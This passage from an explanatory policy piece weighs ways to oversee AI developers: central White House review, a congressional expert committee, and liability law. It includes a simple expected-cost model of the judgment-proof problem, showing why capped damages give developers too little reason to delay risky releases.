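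Another panellist, Laura Stanley, argues for central review by the White House because AI affects every industry and computer scientists may not understand all its consequences. The president's regulatory office can draw on many agencies' expertise, and she thinks its cost-benefit reviews also help to resist capture. Stanley was describing how to supervise a new agency if Congress created one, but the same office could coordinate existing regulators. It would still need someone else to test the models, because it has no laboratory.

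Central control can also make it unclear who is responsible. In the spring of 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to a report cited by Reuters. The coordination problems behind October's planned staff move suggest that adding managers had not settled who was in charge.

Seanhenry VanDyke, the third panellist, sees a problem with having Congress delegate this work. If a law lists only the AI dangers understood today, courts may stop an agency from acting on new ones. If it covers every possible danger, courts may find that Congress gave away too much power. VanDyke suggests a permanent congressional committee with expert staff who could update the law quickly. But Congress rarely passes technology laws quickly, and the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Consumers' Research* has since reduced the second risk, so the committee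 would be more useful as a supplement to an agency than as a substitute for one.

Liability law would require the fewest new institutions. People harmed by an AI system would sue its developer, and the risk of paying damages would encourage developers to find faults before release. Testing would fall to the people who know the model best, and there would be no regulator for the industry to capture. This approach could work well for common and traceable harms, such as injuries to patients caused by a faulty AI medical assistant.

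It works badly for disasters larger than a company can pay for, a weakness that economists call the judgment-proof problem. In a simple model, a developer's expected bill is

*p × q × (H or A, whichever is smaller)*

where *p* is the chance of a disaster, *q* is the chance that victims can prove the developer responsible, *H* is the harm, and *A* is what the developer can pay, including insurance. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer has $100 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to pay at most $1 billion, and less if the cause would be hard to prove. It therefore has too little reason to delay the release. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, although insurers would need to understand the models too, and would have to recruit from the same few experts.
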